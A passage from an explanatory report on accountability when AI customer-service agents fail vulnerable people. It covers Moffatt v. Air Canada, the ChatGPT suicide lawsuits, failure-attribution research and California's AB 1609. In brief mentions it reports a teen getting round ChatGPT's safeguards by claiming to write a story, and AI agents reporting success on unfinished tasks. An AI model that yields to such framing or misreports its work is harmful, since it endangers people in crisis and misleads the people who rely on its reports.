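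Machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and calls this the responsibility gap.

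The models behind support agents usually stay fixed while they serve customers, so they are less like the lift than they may seem. Nobody could have predicted that this particular summary would drop this particular sentence, but that is a lot of foresight to require before holding a company responsible. Thompson points out that executives can be responsible without foreseeing exactly what a given subordinate will do, because some faults are common enough that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Research by Salle and colleagues shows that losing restrictions is a common fault in summaries, so a supplier can know that some summaries will leave out a customer's oxygen machine, even if it can't know which ones.

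Matthias gives an example that better supports the supplier. Software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images is meant for places with no senior pathologist, so it makes no sense to demand that a pathologist check every result. Joan's supplier might similarly reply that its AI agents are there because the office is closed at eleven at night. That is a much weaker excuse for a company that could pay a manager to be on call than for a rural clinic that can't find a pathologist.

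The claim about AI agents is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Matthias describes a responsible person as one who can explain their intentions when asked, or whom others can rightly resent or praise. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but the one Meta's support agent gave a customer who asked about his ticket settled nothing. Even if a future model deserved blame, blaming it wouldn't get Joan compensation or a safer service.

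It may also be true that no employee read Joan's message, but employees chose the short summaries, set the time after which the hardship agent closes a case, and hid the human queue at night. When nobody seems responsible for an outcome, Thompson suggests describing it more narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused an oil spill's environmental harm, but much easier to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no single person at the supplier caused Joan's hospital stay, but somebody approved a handoff record with no field for medical equipment.

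The claim that each company controlled only a part is an instance of the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) describes how hard it is to hold any one official morally responsible for a decision that many officials contributed to. The usual responses are to hold either the people at the top or the whole group responsible, and Thompson thinks both distort the idea of moral responsibility. Thompson looks instead at what each person caused and whether they acted willingly, and then at which of their excuses hold up.

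The 2014 article acknowledges a limit to this approach, which is that the harm can be larger than everyone's shares of blame put together. Joan's case may be an example. A designer kept a record too short, a contractor set a timer too tight, and a manager never asked what would happen to customers who didn't reply. Even together, these faults seem small compared with a night without oxygen.

But the supplier controlled far more than one part. It hired the other companies, decided what their agents would pass to each other, and ran the process that cut Joan off. It could have required a check for medical equipment before any disconnection, whatever the agents had written. The argument therefore fails for the supplier as an organisation, even if it has some force for the individuals involved.

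### Blaming whoever was closest

People who reject the argument can make the opposite mistake and blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame human operators for accidents in automated systems that those operators barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares this to the operator absorbing the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

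One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose clogging started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to blaming only them because that overlooks the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

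Priya, who is only allowed to correct the spelling of an AI agent's draft and send it, could easily end up in the same position. If hers was the last reply Joan received, the supplier's records would show Priya's name and the exact time next to it. The decision that she couldn't change the account might be recorded in the minutes of a meeting two years earlier, or not recorded at all.

### Air Canada's chatbot

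In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on the question, the Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the deployer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused.

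Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

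*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a good reply to a supplier that blames its triage agent, but it has limited weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no court in Britain. Hedley (2024) told a mailing list of lawyers that it was a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today also noted that it isn't a court decision, but called it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

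The Moffatt decision also leaves out several things that would matter to Joan. Moffatt relied on a false statement, but nobody told Joan anything false, so she would need a different claim, such as carelessness in handling her case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the decision doesn't cover how several companies should share liability. The airline also tried to rely on contract terms it never produced, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

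A later ruling is relevant to companies further up the supply chain. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* mentions the case. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including one that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The judge did not find that the claims were true, but the ruling suggests that the developer of the model behind Joan's triage agent shouldn't assume that only the supplier will be sued.

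### What liability leaves open

Making the supplier liable for everything still doesn't put anyone in charge of Joan's case on the night her cylinder runs out. Liability can prevent harm, since companies that expect to pay damages have a reason to be careful, but it works slowly and unevenly. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt got a refund only after the tribunal ordered one a year later.

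Moffatt could wait to be compensated for a plane ticket, but Joan needs somebody with a duty to act the same evening. Requiring each agent to keep a case until another party accepts it is meant to ensure that. Moffatt also kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for months. Many people who are ill or grieving wouldn't manage that, and if few of them claim, the supplier has less reason to fear being held liable.

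To win against the supplier, Joan might not have to prove which agent failed, since the supplier provided all of them. But the supplier needs to know, both to recover money from its contractors and to stop the same thing from happening to someone else.

### Finding the step that failed

Researchers call this failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a definition that later work has largely kept. Let *τ* be the record of everything a team of agents did, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the team failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace what agent *i* did at step *t* with the correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new record *τ*′. The original action was a decisive error if

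*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

In other words, putting that one action right would have turned failure into success. If several actions qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

Joan's case shows why this rule is better for repairing software than for assigning blame. She would have kept her power if the triage agent had mentioned the machine, if the hardship agent had asked about medical needs, or if the supplier had checked before disconnecting her. All three are decisive errors, but the rule picks the triage summary because it came first. A supplier could therefore use the rule to put all the blame on the software firm.

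Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems and asked three experts to find the decisive error in each. The experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Language models did much worse, with best results of 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

Those figures are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooked one of the titles, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent as the source of the error. Across the 184 failures, it identified the correct agent in 72.3% of cases and the correct step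 in 52.7%.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) look more directly at handoffs. They use a model to judge whether the receiving agent in each selected handoff used the information faithfully, misread it, passed on another agent's mistake or repaired it. Adding these judgements to a map of which agents relied on which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while the map alone gave mixed results. Analysing the 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90 in total, so cost need not stop a supplier from trying something similar.

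| Method and test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results, 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, same failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, errors planted by researchers | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, natural failures of one hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |

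Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. When Guo and colleagues' method flagged a decision as misusing its source, that decision was the decisive error 59.5% of the time in one set with planted errors, but only 11.9% of the time in the natural failures. Joan's case would be a natural failure. It would also be harder because the tests start with a known failure, while the software firm's log would show a completed transfer and the debt-support company's log would show a customer who didn't reply to an offer.

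Part of the trouble may be expecting a single answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They disagreed about which steps were to blame in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. When the researchers accepted any expert's reasonable answer as correct and sampled models several times, the models matched human judgement well. The researchers conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are.

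This helps a supplier looking for things to fix, since it can work through every plausible fault in the log. It is less helpful to companies arguing over a bill, because each could find a reasonable analysis that blames another. Investigators can currently use these tools to choose which handoffs to read first, but a method shouldn't be used to decide who pays if it identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of natural failures.

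### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Courts in the United States face a growing number of claims about ChatGPT and people in crisis. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had actively helped him. According to press reports cited by Axios, ChatGPT also repeatedly suggested a helpline, and he got round its safeguards by saying he was writing a story.

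The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was falsely promised a human, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their lawyers' page, Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, lists claims that include wrongful death, aiding and encouraging suicide, negligent design, failure to warn, and strict liability for a defective product. Under strict liability, the family generally has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The case has been grouped with similar suits in coordinated proceeding number 5431 in San Francisco Superior Court.

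Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and Florida had already sued in June. The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. If a court accepts that, a company could be liable for what it told the public about its safeguards as well as for what happened in a particular conversation.

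Private suits have also continued. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in the same week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These are all allegations, and neither the number of suits nor a judge's decision to group them proves any of them. OpenAI's defences are unproven too. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That is close to the argument that nobody is responsible because no employee saw the user's case, and a ruling on it could matter to every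 company whose AI agents talk to people without staff following the conversations.

But even a clear ruling against OpenAI would settle only part of Joan's problem. Her supplier and its three contractors can each say that somebody else controlled the rest of the service, which OpenAI can't easily say because it built the model, designed ChatGPT and runs it.

### What a supplier can arrange beforehand

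Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to name the people responsible in advance. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's design, and specific people should then have the job of monitoring and correcting that design. If they neglect it, it is clear whom to blame. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding this. It declined to assign individual blame and wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", phrases that don't identify which jobs needed to change.

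Joan's supplier could name a human owner for each type of case. One manager might be responsible for every customer who depends on medical equipment, whichever company's agent is talking to them. The manager would check that the handoff record has a field for medical equipment, test whether that field is preserved in each transfer, and find out what happens to customers who stop replying. The manager wouldn't read every conversation, and each customer would still need a case owner who acts that night.

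The supplier risks appointing a scapegoat, as it would if it made Priya a case owner. It should write down the manager's powers along with the name, including the power to change the handoff record, get logs from the contractors and switch off an agent that keeps losing information. If the manager asks for a change and the directors refuse, the supplier should write that down too.

Contracts can require the other companies to do their part. The software firm could promise to pass on every stop instruction word for word, and the debt-support company could promise never to close a case just because the customer hasn't replied. The AI developer could give notice before it changes the model, so the supplier can retest the handoff records. The contracts should also set out who pays for which failures and how quickly each company must hand over its logs.

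However, a small supplier may have to accept a large AI developer's standard terms, and a debt-support company that pays a penalty for every mishandled medical case has a reason to refuse medical cases. The contracts set how the companies split the cost. Joan hasn't signed any of them, and the supplier shouldn't use them to send her from one company to the next for an answer.

None of this can work well if each company keeps its own log and no one can combine them. With a single case log, Joan's case would have one number from her first message onwards. Every company would record what its agent received and sent on, which version of the model and instructions it used, and who accepted the case. The log should show each transfer both as sent and as received, because part of a summary can be cut off between systems. Guo and colleagues warn that their method depends on having the relevant steps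 on record, and a human investigator needs those records too.

A log like this would hold details of Joan's health, her debts and her husband's death, so the supplier would have to limit who can open which parts. It would help on the night only if software or a person was watching it for stalled cases. It would also record the last click before an accident far better than the decisions that led to it. To be fair to somebody like Priya, the supplier has to keep a second record of who chose the settings, who approved them, and what they knew about the risks at the time.

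## What the law counts as reaching a person

Contracts between Joan's supplier and its contractors settle who pays for a mishandled case, but they don't entitle Joan to talk to a person. That right has to come from legislation or a regulator. Laws define it using different terms, including "customer service agent", "human intervention" and "human oversight", and an AI agent could fulfil some of the resulting duties but not others. Several of these laws apply only when the customer asks, which doesn't help people who don't know they can ask.

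### California's right to ask for a person

California has the clearest rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in *AB 1609* (2026) by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, defines a customer service agent as "a natural person" who serves customers as the company's employee, contractor or representative. No AI agent can meet that definition, so even the duty agent imagined earlier, which could block a disconnection and wake a manager, wouldn't count.

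The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual U.S. revenue, and customers whose account address is in California. At least during its regular business hours, such a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. When a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to a person within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer has got through, the business must also try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and all the waits together under an hour. The 15-minute deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

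An appointment is enough to satisfy California's rule, so a customer who asks for a person at five on a Friday afternoon could lawfully get a call on Monday afternoon. The rule is therefore less strict than the headline of PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) makes it sound.

The law also bars a business from representing a chatbot as human, and requires the business to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A company that announced "a supervisor has joined the chat" when the supervisor was a second AI agent would have to disclose that the supervisor was an AI.

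Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting is a separate violation. If a company failed 1,000 customers, its maximum penalty could be $5,000 or nearly $10 million, depending on how a court counted violations. A company satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply with the law. A company with a sensible staffing plan could therefore miss the deadline fairly often without breaking the law.

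Some exemptions cover services that ill people depend on. Hospitals are exempt for anything connected with health care, including appointments, referrals, emergency services and billing. Earlier drafts exempted only nonprofit general acute care hospitals (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026), but the final law also exempts acute psychiatric hospitals. Phone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state's rules for those industries, but electricity companies aren't on the list of exemptions.

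The law also leaves out services that have a free option and a paid upgrade, so it seems not to cover ChatGPT. Daniel Fisk Bennett spent days making no progress with Meta's support agent over a Facebook page. The law probably wouldn't help a Californian in his position either, because Facebook doesn't charge for an ordinary page.

### If Joan lived in California

Suppose Joan lives in Fresno and gets her electricity from a large California company. When she writes at eleven at night, the office is closed, and AB 1609 doesn't require anyone to be there. Her message wouldn't trigger the law at eleven in the morning either, because she doesn't ask for a person. AB 1609 has no rule about customers who should be handed over to a person without having to ask.

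Joan might not realise that she can ask for a person. In June the bill required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to do so, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The final law requires only a simple one, and a business can comply by responding to commonly understood commands or spoken requests. A chat window with no visible button would therefore comply if typing "agent" reached a person. People who deal with call centres every week learn to do that, but Joan may not have, because her husband always handled the bills.

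AB 1609 lets a business choose between menus and spoken requests, so one that accepts spoken requests doesn't have to offer a key to press. That choice could also fail someone who has trouble speaking, such as the stroke patient in South Yorkshire whom Emma couldn't understand.

If Joan does get through to a person, the law doesn't require that person to have any power to help her. Priya, who could only correct the spelling of an AI agent's drafts, would probably qualify as a customer service agent. The law also doesn't stop Priya from sending Joan back to the billing agent a minute later.

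AB 1609 also excuses businesses during an emergency, but only if the emergency is the reason they can't comply. It names "public safety power shutoff events", which are planned power cuts that Californian utilities use to prevent wildfires. Some allowance is fair, because phone lines are bound to be busy during one. But a power cut is also when someone with an oxygen concentrator most needs to reach the electricity company.

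California uses a different trigger for food delivery platforms. A law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 allows them to use automated customer service, but Restaurant Dive reports that they must let customers promptly connect with a person if automation can't address the issue. This is better for customers who wouldn't think to ask for a person, provided that somebody notices when automation has failed. AI agents can't be relied on to notice, since many report success on tasks they haven't completed.

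### The dispute over AB 1609

The bill became much looser on its way through the legislature. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) comments on the March version, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes the April one.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Final law |
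|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person after asking | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Other duties to the customer | A complaints process for people who can't reach anyone | An estimate of the wait, and a choice of text, email or phone | None of these |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, for repeated failures | $10,000 | $5,000 at first, then $10,000 |

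From April on, the bill required only a good-faith effort to meet the time limits. The Assembly committee thought this greatly reduced the burden on business.

Supporters argued that customers were getting stuck. The Assembly committee called this especially harmful in urgent or sensitive matters such as debts, legal rights and health care. It cited an Ipsos survey in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem, and only 35% said chatbots solved problems effectively. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that chatbots had become common "and everybody hates them". That is an exaggeration, since Healthwatch Doncaster heard from plenty of patients who preferred their surgery's AI receptionist.

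A union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the bill and openly wanted to protect jobs as well as customers. That aim is legitimate and doesn't weaken the evidence about stuck customers. But protecting jobs is a reason for the law to require a transfer to a human even where an AI agent would serve the customer just as well.

In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of a coalition of industries, the California Chamber of Commerce asked that companies be able to use AI assistants to deal with a problem "prior to allowing customers to request escalation to a natural person". This makes sense for a forgotten password, since an AI agent can fix that in a minute and every password request in the human queue delays someone like Joan. But if the AI stage were compulsory, the AI agent, or whoever configured it, would decide when Joan had tried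 hard enough to be allowed to ask for a person.

The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill doesn't prohibit chatbots and only requires access to a person, including when a chatbot isn't solving the problem in a reasonable time. The final law doesn't mention a compulsory AI stage. A company can still have AI greet every customer and keep trying to help, but the 15 minutes run from the customer's request. Any time the AI agent then spends asking more troubleshooting questions counts toward the 15 minutes.

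The Chamber also warned that deadlines would make staff rush, show less empathy and make more mistakes. Checking a caller's identity and legal authority takes time, and hurrying it makes fraud more likely. This matters for Joan, whose account is in her late husband's name. The final law limits how long she waits rather than how long she talks, which answers part of the objection. But if a company doesn't hire more staff, managers will notice that a careful half-hour with Joan keeps other people waiting.

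The Chamber also argued that emotionally difficult cases need careful triage by technology and trained staff before anyone picks up the phone. The appointment option allows for this. A company could book Joan a call with its bereavement team at nine the next morning instead of connecting her to whoever is free, which would serve some customers better.

The Chamber got much of what it asked for. It had proposed that "commercially reasonable and practicable practices" count as good faith, and the final law uses nearly the same phrase. Lawmakers also halved the penalty for an initial violation, though the Chamber had wanted $2,500 and a chance to fix the problem first. They removed the attorney general's power to write further rules and exempted lines that only employees or other businesses use.

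InternetWorks, a trade group, predicted that companies would drop helpful AI tools, because offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger a duty to provide human support to every user. The final law applies to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot, so dropping one wouldn't remove the duty. A company could avoid the deadline by steering customers towards web forms, which are exempt from it but would serve Joan worse than a good AI agent.

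The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that a five-minute limit ignored ordinary peaks in demand. The longer deadline and the appointment option largely address that objection. The foundation also pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to record response times, so prosecutors would have to prove repeated failures from complaints alone. The final law, AB 1609, no longer includes the complaints process. It still doesn't require companies to record response times or keep call and chat records, though prosecutors can demand any that exist.

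The Foundation instead proposed a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or by AI. This has an advantage over AB 1609, which a company could satisfy by connecting Joan to Priya within 15 minutes, even if Joan's problem remained unresolved. But it is hard to decide who should judge whether a case has been resolved, since neither a company's containment rate nor an AI agent's own account is reliable. A workable standard would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether Joan still had electricity a month later.

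### A person with the power to change a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

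Under guidance that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Priya would fail this test. Two of the conditions for an escalation, competence and authority, therefore already have a counterpart in European law.

A company can't easily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work with another company. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German firm that produces credit scores for lenders, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, if one company's AI agent scores a customer and another company's staff nearly always follow the score, the decision may still count as automated.

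The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". It lets companies make more decisions this way, but people can still obtain human intervention and contest the result. If software at Joan's supplier decided on its own to cut off her electricity, she could ask for a person to reconsider.

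But this right applies only to decisions, and much of what goes wrong for Joan doesn't look like a decision. When the hardship agent closes her case because she has gone to bed, the supplier could argue that it hasn't decided anything about her. She would also have to know about the right and use it. Under the GDPR, companies generally have a month to respond to such a request, which is reasonable for a refused loan but too long for someone whose back-up oxygen will last a few hours.

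EU Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, comes closer to AB 1609 and has applied since June 2026. When a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, consumers have a right to request and obtain human intervention before they sign a contract. After signing, they have that right only "in justified cases", which the article doesn't define.

Someone who loses their job two years into a loan would therefore have to show that their case is justified, although they may need to talk to a person far more than they did when they applied. The California Chamber of Commerce proposed the opposite priority, asking that AB 1609 leave out prospective customers because they can go to a competitor, while existing customers can get support from only one company. That reasoning is sound for people in debt, who often can't switch. The final law covers both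 groups.

### Overseeing a system without meeting its users

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't entitle users to speak to the person overseeing them. The oversight duties don't apply yet. When they do, Article 14 will require developers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 will require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

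The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. It doesn't include ordinary customer service, so the Act probably wouldn't require anyone to oversee Joan's billing agent. Even with a high-risk system, the person overseeing it could do everything the Act requires while every user talked only to AI. A hospital might assign a well-trained nurse to monitor its emergency triage system and stop it if necessary, but that oversight requirement wouldn't entitle a patient to speak to the nurse.

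EU consumer law covers contact between companies and customers, though it was written with phones and email in mind. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by German consumer groups that Amazon didn't display its phone number clearly enough. The court held that a company doesn't always have to offer a phone number, as long as customers can reach it quickly and communicate efficiently. Online chat, a contact form or a callback service can be enough.

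The judgment doesn't settle whether the chat has to be with a person. An AI agent that sorts out a wrong delivery in two minutes is quick and efficient, so a company could reasonably argue that it meets the standard. Emma would have met it for many callers, but not for the woman it couldn't understand. EU lawmakers have since required online sellers to give a phone number and an email address, but an AI agent can answer both.

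### British rules for vulnerable customers

British regulators put more weight on what happens to the customer. Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to deliver good outcomes and to support customers in a way that meets their needs, including those of vulnerable people. Firms must respond to what they know or should have found out, so customers don't have to ask for special treatment. The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerability also encourages firms to offer several channels of contact.

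None of this requires a firm to pass every vulnerable customer to a person. A firm could use an AI agent that gave these customers the support they needed, but it would have trouble defending one that supported them badly, however quickly it answered. The FCA enforces the duty. Customers can't sue a firm simply for breaching it, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

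Ofgem regulates Joan's supplier, and its licence conditions include a more direct protection. Between October and March, a supplier must not disconnect a customer for debt if it knows or has reason to believe that they are of pension age and live alone. It must also take all reasonable steps to avoid disconnecting a home in winter if someone there is disabled or chronically sick. Joan qualifies under both rules.

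These rules would protect Joan's electricity supply in January whether she had reached a duty manager, Priya or an AI agent, but they depend on what the supplier knows. She told the triage agent about her machine and her husband's death, and the supplier would struggle to argue that it had no reason to believe what she wrote in its own chat window. The supplier's debt software might still act first if that information never reached it. The rules also give her less protection in July, when her oxygen concentrator needs just as much electricity.

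### Crisis referrals from companion chatbots

California has separate rules for companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from letting such a chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the protocol must include a notification referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line.

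SB 243 requires only a referral to a crisis service, with no further step to connect the user with someone. It also doesn't define a crisis service as one staffed by humans, although hotlines such as 988 do have human counsellors.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many of these notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how many users contacted a crisis service or reached a counsellor. Two companies that each showed 10,000 notifications would report the same number, even if 3,000 users of one reached a counsellor and only 30 users of the other did. Measuring the human-reach rate, the share of at-risk users who get through to a person, would be difficult without tracking people who may want privacy. But companies could at least count how many users pressed the button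 to call a helpline.

SB 243 gives individuals more power than AB 1609 does. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But the law doesn't cover chatbots used only for customer service. If Joan told her supplier's AI agent that she didn't want to go on living without her husband, SB 243 wouldn't require it to refer her to anyone. The law can cover general chatbots, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

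California has gone further for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the text of Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, if a company that allows child users determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provide a way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. It can't choose to notify the parent if that risks serious harm to the child, and if it does notify the parent, it must tell the child.

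Notifying a parent doesn't depend on a request from the child, so it can bring in someone who can go to the child's room. A direct link to 988 saves the child from finding a number, but the child still has to use it. A company can choose to provide the link, even if the child never presses it. Public prosecutors can enforce Adam's Law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue.

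| Rule | Who has to receive the user | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Could the recipient be an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609 | A natural person, with no particular powers | The customer asks | Public prosecutors | No |
| GDPR Article 22 and its UK replacement | A person who can change the decision | The user seeks intervention in a significant automated decision | Data protection authorities and courts | No |
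| EU financial services directive | A human | The consumer asks while using online tools | National authorities | No |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, though a person must oversee the system | The system is high-risk | National authorities | Yes |
| EU rules on contact | Anyone who can communicate quickly and efficiently | The company sells to consumers online | National authorities and courts | Possibly |
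| FCA and Ofgem rules | Anyone who can meet the customer's needs | The company knows, or should know, of the need | The FCA and Ofgem | Yes, if it provides enough protection |
| SB 243 | A crisis service, if the user contacts it | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | An injured person, by suing | The law doesn't exclude it |
| Adam's Law | A parent, or a crisis line if the child uses the link | The company finds an imminent threat to a child | Public prosecutors, and the child or a parent | A parent, no; a crisis line, unclear |

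### Bringing in a human without a request

AB 1988, a California bill on companion chatbots, would bring in an employee even if the user didn't ask for one. According to the Assembly committee's description of the version before it in April 2026, the chatbot would respond to a "credible crisis expression" by encouraging the user to seek human support and showing the details for 988. Such an expression is a statement that reasonably indicates an intention or desire to harm oneself or others. If the user made another within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context, chosen what to do and documented the reasons.

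The moderator would have to be the company's employee or agent and would be responsible for the decision. Neither AB 1609 nor SB 243 assigns a person responsibility for the case. Depending on the company's policy, the moderator could end the pause, suspend the account, or notify the user's contacts or the authorities. But the April version doesn't require the moderator to speak to the user, so this would be a review by a person rather than a handover to one.

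It also sets no deadline for the review, and the chatbot would stay silent in the meantime. The bill's author argued that the pause would direct people towards trained professionals. For some, a break in a conversation that was making things worse could save their life. Others might have nobody else they were willing to talk to at that hour, and would be left with a message telling them to wait. A company that used such a pause would need overnight moderators and a way for users to reach a counsellor while they waited.

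Californian lawmakers have also tried to control who makes triage decisions in health care. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes several bills the legislature passed in 2026. One of them, SB 903, would require licensed professionals to review and approve certain uses of AI in mental health care, including triage and screening. A professional would already have a part in deciding where the user went, so the user wouldn't have to ask for a person.

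Tobey and colleagues also describe AB 2575, which would protect health workers' freedom to override AI recommendations about diagnosis and treatment. If a patient sued over harm from a recommendation, the companies that built or used the AI couldn't use the worker's choice as a defense. Nurses whose employer expected them to routinely approve an AI agent's recommendations would gain the freedom to disagree and some protection from blame. Priya works for an energy supplier, so even in California the bill wouldn't cover her.

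## How well AI and human recipients serve people at risk

AB 1609 will give many Californian customers the right to speak to a person, but that helps someone like Joan only if the person serves her better than an AI agent would. Few studies follow what happens to people after they talk to either one. Instead, researchers mostly test AI recipients on invented conversations and grade what the AI writes, while officials judge crisis lines by how many people get through. Most of the AI tests concern suicide and self-harm, so they apply only indirectly to an energy supplier.

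### Noticing that someone is in danger

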